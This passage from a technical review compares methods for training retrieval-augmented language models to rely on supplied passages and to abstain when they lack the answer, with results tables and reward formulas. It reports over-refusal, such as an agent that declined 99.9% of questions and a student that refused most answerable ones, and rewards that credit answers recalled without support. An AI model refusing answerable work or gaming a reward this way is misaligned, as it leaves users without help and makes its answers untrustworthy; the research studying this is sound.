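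TRACE, the training recipe in *Parameters vs. Context*, removes a narrower group of examples. It drops an example only if neither the passages nor the student's memory supports the benchmark answer. This removes examples that would teach guessing but keeps those that train recall. *Parameters vs. Context* treats the dropped cases as part of a separate problem, detecting unanswerable questions, so the student gets no practice at abstaining.

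### Keeping only supported teacher answers

A developer can use a checker to keep only the teacher answers that the passages support. Chen and colleagues filtered examples this way to train a medical search agent, a model that issues its own searches before answering. A stronger teacher model wrote the searches, evidence and answers. The team kept an example only if the final answer was correct and the teacher's claims had a high enough average score from an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

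An answer with a false claim can still have a high average score. If three claims score 0.95 and a fourth scores 0.15, the average is 0.75, which might pass. The team avoided this problem in the next stage of training by requiring every claim to pass separately. When the student had been trained only on the filtered examples, 16.5% of its claims still had no citation or cited a source that didn't support them. The team didn't report a comparison with training on unfiltered teacher answers, so the filter's effect is unknown.

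Requiring a correct final answer also discards abstentions, because they don't match the benchmark answer. To keep them, a developer has to drop that requirement and check only whether the passages support the teacher's answer. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, a perfect checker would then keep 720 teacher answers, including all 120 abstentions. But an entailment model is poorly suited to checking abstentions, because a statement like "the passages do not identify the laboratory" describes the passages and doesn't appear in them. A sufficiency rater like the one Joren and colleagues built could check abstentions instead.

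Even a perfect support filter doesn't guarantee that the student will rely on its passages, as Goyal and colleagues' SQuAD result showed.

### Replacing the target with an abstention

Joren and colleagues found that training on mixtures of benchmark answers and "I don't know" raised abstention only slightly, and a later experiment with search agents had a similar result. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 examples from a stronger teacher and varied the share of refusals among them. They averaged the results over three datasets of multi-step questions, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

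| Refusals in training | Abstained | Correct, all questions | Correct, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| 20% | 13.1% | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 10.7% | 50.5% | 57.0% |

Making refusals 10% of the training examples was a worthwhile tradeoff: accuracy fell by half a point, and the answers the student did attempt became noticeably more reliable. Raising the share to 30% brought no further gain. The student seems to have learned roughly how often to refuse, but not much about which questions to refuse.

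Another way to choose the targets is to base them on what the student knows. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, did this for questions without passages. They had each model answer the training questions and averaged the log-probability it gave to its own answer tokens. For the questions with the lowest averages, they set the target to "I'm not sure", and for the rest they kept the model's own answer. This procedure needs no correct answers, yet across six models they could not distinguish its results from those of a version that used correct answers.

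With this method, the models left most questions unanswered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of attempted answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model attempted only 38% of the questions. Qwen3 4B attempted only 9%. The method also can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, and those wrong answers become its training targets.

None of these studies tried the same selection with passages in the prompt. It might suit RAG well, because a student's confidence would then reflect both the passages and the knowledge stored in its weights. That would produce a model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong, rather than whenever its passages are insufficient.

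### Learning abstention from two teachers

On-policy distillation can also teach abstention, since the teacher scores the student's own refusals and guesses. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, added a second teacher that was weaker than the student. Their method looks for tokens where the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers, and moves the student towards the strong teacher and away from the weak one. For a candidate token $v$, the loss contains the term

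$$-\,m_v\, q(v)\, \tanh\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_s(v)}{\pi_w(v)}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the student's probability, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_w$ are the strong and weak teachers' probabilities. The switch $m_v$ is 1 if $q$ lies between $\pi_s$ and $\pi_w$ by a clear margin and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the passages don't mention a laboratory, and the student is about to write its first word. The strong teacher gives the opening word of an abstention a probability of 0.6, the student gives it 0.3 and the weak teacher 0.1. The tanh factor is +0.95, so training makes the abstention more likely. The strong teacher gives "CERN" a probability of 0.2, the student 0.5 and the weak teacher 0.7. The factor is −0.85, so training makes that answer less likely.

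The team tested this on SQuAD 2.0, which pairs each question with a text that may not contain the answer. The table shows the overall share of exactly correct responses and the rate of correct abstention. "Ordinary distillation" refers to the best of three standard versions for each student.

| | Qwen3 1.7B, correct | Qwen3 1.7B, abstention | Llama 3.2 3B, correct | Llama 3.2 3B, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
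| Before training | 60.1% | 55.7% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| Strong teacher | 68.4% | 62.3% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 71.4% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| With the weak teacher | 72.1% | 71.6% | 69.0% | 73.0% |

The trained students correctly abstained about 72% of the time and did better than their strong teachers. Overall correctness also rose, so they weren't just refusing everything. However, most of the improvement came from ordinary distillation, and the weak teacher raised abstention by only about 2 points.

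The choice of training questions probably helped. Hou and colleagues kept questions that the strong teacher got right at least once in eight attempts and the weak teacher never did. On SQuAD 2.0, abstaining is the correct response to an unanswerable question, so this filter kept correct abstentions, which made up 27% of one training set and 50% of the other. The same filter would discard abstentions on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, where every question has a benchmark answer. SQuAD 2.0 is also easier than a typical RAG prompt because each question comes with one text instead of several retrieved passages. Even so, the students failed to abstain in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

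### Showing the same question with good and bad retrieval

Bhushan and colleagues' PA-RAG keeps the correct answer as the target even when the passages lack it. This is meant to fix a flaw in RAFT, which gives each question either a supporting passage or only irrelevant ones. A student trained with RAFT may memorize the facts behind the questions that have only irrelevant passages and depend on the passages for the rest.

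To show this, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on questions about a technical book. Questions from chapters 1 to 3 all came with useless passages, and those from chapters 4 and 5 all came with useful ones. They compared this student with one trained by PA-RAG, which mixed the two conditions within every chapter. The table gives the share of words in the reference answers that also appeared in the students' answers.

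| Test questions | Retrieved passages | Conditions split by chapter | PA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1–3 (useless passages in training) | Useless | 71.3% | 70.9% |
| Chapters 1–3 | Useful | 76.0% | 79.9% |
| Chapters 4–5 (useful passages in training) | Useless | 68.1% | 75.0% |
| Chapters 4–5 | Useful | 79.1% | 80.5% |

The first student made less use of good passages on subjects where its training passages had always been useless. On subjects where the training passages had always been useful, it learned less of the content and did badly without passages. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on unsupported targets leads a model to ignore its passages, and it suggests that the habit can be specific to a subject.

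In the full recipe, a larger model also uses the source text to write about five differently worded answers to each question. The recipe adds general instructions with the student's own earlier replies so the student forgets less. The next table shows how often a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted the answers for two books published after Mistral's training.

| Training | Book 1, source missed | Book 1, source found | Book 2, source missed | Book 2, source found |
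|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 94.1% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| RAFT | 78.4% | 87.6% | 75.1% | 78.5% |
| RAFT, each question with good and bad retrieval | 78.3% | 87.5% | 74.8% | 79.9% |
| PA-RAG | 89.8% | 96.1% | 82.8% | 87.4% |

Showing each question under both conditions added almost nothing to RAFT's score from this judge and about 2 points to its score from a second judge. The varied answers mattered much more. Without them, PA-RAG's overall score on the first book fell from 93.6% to 84.6%, about the same as RAFT's. RAFT probably did well enough because it assigns the conditions at random, so every chapter has some questions under each condition.

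PA-RAG suits a company that wants its model to learn a fixed set of documents. It needs a capable model to write the questions and several answers to each, and training takes longer. It did not improve results on 50 questions about Wikipedia subjects that Mistral probably knew already. Its training examples also include no abstentions, so the model still has to guess when asked about something outside the documents.

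### False passages, with opposite targets

Developers also train on passages that contain false statements, not just passages that lack the answer, and they disagree about how the model should respond. ConFiQA, a question-answering benchmark that Bi and colleagues released in 2025, contains passages with altered facts. Some of its questions need one step of reasoning, and others need several, with the facts altered for one or more of the steps. A passage in this style might falsely place Room 404 at Bell Labs.

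*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) counts "Bell Labs" as correct for such a passage, because the aim is to train a model that reports what its passages contain. The researchers trained a small classifier on a model's activations for facts before and after an edit, to detect statements that contradict the model's memory. They marked those statements in the prompt and fine-tuned the model with an extra loss term that penalizes low attention to them. On single-step ConFiQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the altered answer 49.0% of the time before training and 91.7% afterwards. Some of the gain comes from another part of the method, which removes irrelevant sentences before the model processes the passages.

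Context-DPO, an alternative that trains a model to prefer answers that follow the passage, raised Llama's score to 76.7% but left Qwen3 8B's unchanged at about 64%. It didn't improve Llama's score on ordinary SQuAD passages. Goyal and colleagues' counterfactual examples had similarly uneven effects.

TRACE uses the same benchmark with the opposite target. When a passage is false and the student remembers the truth, the target is the true answer. To find the student's typical mistakes, the developers have it answer each question while a stronger model criticizes its answers over several rounds. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer $y^+$ and lowers that of a wrong answer $y^-$ from the debate. Leaving out the averaging over tokens and the weights for different kinds of example, the loss is

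$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^+) - \lambda \log\left(1 - p(y^-)\right)$$

The second logarithm adds 2.30 to the loss if the student gives "Bell Labs" a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1.

| Qwen2.5 7B, single-step ConFiQA questions | Correct passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without passages | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Untrained, with passages | 74.4% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 22.0% |
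| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% |

With false passages, the TRACE student gave the true answer a little more often than the untrained model did with no passages at all, so memory probably limits how much higher this score can go. The student also used correct passages better than before training. It is less clear how it tells correct passages from false ones, since altered passages may contain signs of the alteration that a student can learn. TRACE also took all its passages from benchmarks instead of running a retriever. On HotpotQA, where useful and useless passages appear together, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning (29.3% against 30.1%).

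Training of this kind can also cut answers short. Some student models answered "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States". TRACE penalizes stopping early and gives more weight to the last words of an answer. Without these additions, its average score on ConFiQA fell from 65.5% to 61.4%, a larger drop than removing the debate caused.

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) avoids the choice between the passage and memory. Each training example contains a real passage and a fictitious one on the same subject, and GPT-4o wrote the target answer from the real passage. An answer counted as accurate if it used only information from the real passage. Llama 3.1 8B was accurate on 77.0% of the test questions before training and 98.2% afterwards.

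Every target in this recipe has support in the passages, but the result may not carry over to real retrieval errors. GPT-4o also wrote the fictitious passages, so the student could have learned to discount text written in GPT-4o's style. Since one passage is always right, the student gets no training on cases where all of them are wrong or useless.

### Rewarding the answer, whatever its source

Reinforcement learning doesn't use fixed targets, but the reward can still favor answers from memory. Many search agents are rewarded for matching the benchmark answer, whether or not anything they retrieved supports it. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that such a reward can't distinguish an agent that used its evidence from one that searched needlessly and then recalled the answer. *SIGHT* (2026) gives credit for finding evidence, but only 0.2 and only when the final answer is wrong, so an agent that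 correctly answers "CERN" from memory after a useless search still gets full credit.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined agents trained in this way. Search-R1, a well-known example, properly used what it had just retrieved in only 56% of cases on HotpotQA, according to a model that judged its reasoning. Adding rewards for faithful reasoning improved that measure by about 14% and raised accuracy. The low score alone doesn't prove that the original reward caused the problem, since the paper gives no comparable figure from before training.

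Chen and colleagues do have a before and after. Starting from the student that they had fine-tuned on filtered teacher examples, they rewarded only correct answers to medical exam questions. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, while the share of claims without proper support rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then made the credit for a correct answer conditional on support:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + \lambda_2 r_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{concise}}$$

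The first term is 1 for a correct answer, but only if $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive. That score is the average support for the claims, and it becomes a penalty if any claim lacks support from the source it cites. The other terms reward relevant searches and discourage excessive ones, because an agent could otherwise keep adding citations until one happened to fit. With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy, which was 75.1%. But the formula doesn't reward abstaining, so when the search fails, the agent can't honestly earn the credit for a correct answer and earns nothing by admitting the failure.

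### Rewarding abstention

The simplest way to encourage abstention is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed $r$ for declining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining when the probability of being correct is above $r$, so $r$ has the same role as the threshold $c/(1+c)$.

In practice, a fixed reward for abstaining can lead to far too many refusals. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with $r = 0.05$, it refused 99.9% of questions. Answering should have earned far more reward, since an agent trained with no reward for abstaining reached 49% accuracy. But because refusing takes no skill, the agent settled on it before learning to search.

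They therefore set the reward separately for each question $q$, using the share $p_q$ of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right:

$$r(q) = 1 - \max(p_q,\, 0.05)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how readily the agent answers. If the agent is right 30% of the time and $\gamma$ is 1, abstaining earns 0.70 on average and answering earns 0.30, so the agent should abstain. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, abstaining earns 0.21, so the agent should answer. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected. The results below are for agents that were first trained on a teacher's examples.

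| Reward for abstaining | Correct, all questions | Abstained | Correct, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Set by question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Setting the reward separately for each question lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the fixed reward of 0.2, and the attempted answers were slightly more reliable. But the three-way reward doesn't check whether the passages support the answer. It teaches an agent to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, so an agent that reliably remembers "CERN" would still learn to answer after a useless search.

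Zhao and colleagues directly reward the model for judging whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. Half of their training prompts included the supporting passage, and the other half had a distracting passage in its place. They used several retrievers so that the useless passages ranged from obviously irrelevant to nearly right. A response earns 0.5 for the correct format and 1 more for correctly declaring the passages sufficient or insufficient. If they are sufficient, it can earn more for quoting the right evidence and giving the right answer. If they are insufficient, the optional answer from memory earns nothing, so training doesn't encourage memorization.

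The team compared this method with others, including ARENA and TrustAlign, on HotpotQA, using Qwen3 4B for every method. ARENA uses reinforcement learning with a reward that doesn't account for missing evidence, and TrustAlign trains on preferences for well-supported responses.

| Training | Correct when the passages had the evidence | Flagged or declined when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 89.5% | 60.8% |
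| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

TrustAlign's student refused far too often. It almost always noticed missing evidence, but it correctly answered only about one in nine of the questions it had evidence for. ARENA's student refused too rarely. GRACE did best overall, though it improved on a good prompt by only a few points and needed data in which people had marked the supporting sentences. It was less successful with Llama 3.1 8B, where training raised correct answers from 27.4% to 88.9% but lowered the rate of flagging missing evidence from 89.2% to 44.6%.

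### The cost to other abilities

Training a model to stick to supplied text can make it worse at following open-ended instructions. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, an early conversational model, on question answering and summarization with supporting text. Its answers became more faithful to the text, but its score for following open-ended instructions, as judged by GPT-4, fell by 37.9%. Shorter replies explain only part of this drop. On a sample of general instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among replies that were about as long as before.

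Conversely, when the team took a model they had trained on supplied texts and trained it on general instructions, its faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

The usual remedy is to mix both kinds of data. Wu and colleagues got better results by adding a second step. A model trained on such a mixture wrote several replies to each prompt, and they trained it further on the replies that scored highest for helpfulness, faithfulness and accuracy. With 8,000 of these examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over mixing alone, with no loss in following instructions. These were small models from 2023, so the effect may differ in size for current ones. But the PA-RAG paper reported a milder version of the problem in 2025. Training with RAFT lowered Mistral's average score on four general benchmarks by about 5 points, while PA-RAG, which mixes in general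 instructions, lowered it by 1 to 2.

### One question under each treatment

The table shows these treatments applied to the Room 404 question. The prompt contains only the page about mistyped addresses unless the table mentions another passage, and the benchmark answer is "CERN".

| Treatment | What training reinforces |
|---|---|
| Keep the benchmark answer | "CERN." |
| Drop the example | Nothing |
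| Replace the target | "The passages do not identify the laboratory." |
| Keep supported teacher answers | The teacher's abstention, if it abstained. Nothing, if it wrote "CERN" from memory. |
| Contrastive distillation | Words of the student's own reply that the strong teacher favors and the weak one doesn't, probably those of an abstention |
| PA-RAG | "CERN", in several wordings, both with this page and with one that gives the answer |
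| Counterfactual passage that names Bell Labs, to train faithfulness | "Bell Labs." |
| TRACE, with the same false passage | "CERN" and not "Bell Labs", if the student knows the answer. Otherwise nothing. |
| *Finetune-RAG*, with a true and a false passage | "The room was at CERN," written from the true passage |
| Reward for the benchmark answer | "CERN", from any source |
| Reward conditional on support | "CERN", only if a cited passage supports it |
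| Reward for abstaining, set by question | An abstention if the agent is usually wrong, "CERN" if it is usually right |
| GRACE | A statement that the evidence is insufficient. Adding "CERN" earns nothing. |

Some of these treatments conflict in a shared training set unless the prompts differ. For the same question and false passage, the target is "Bell Labs" in faithfulness training but "CERN" in TRACE, and nothing in the input shows the student which applies. Abstaining and answering "CERN" from memory conflict in the same way for the page about mistyped addresses. A developer who needs both behaviors could distinguish them in the prompt, for example by telling the model to use only the passages when the target is an abstention and allowing other knowledge when the target is a remembered answer. Models already respond strongly to such instructions without special training, so this may be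 easier to teach than a single rule for every prompt.
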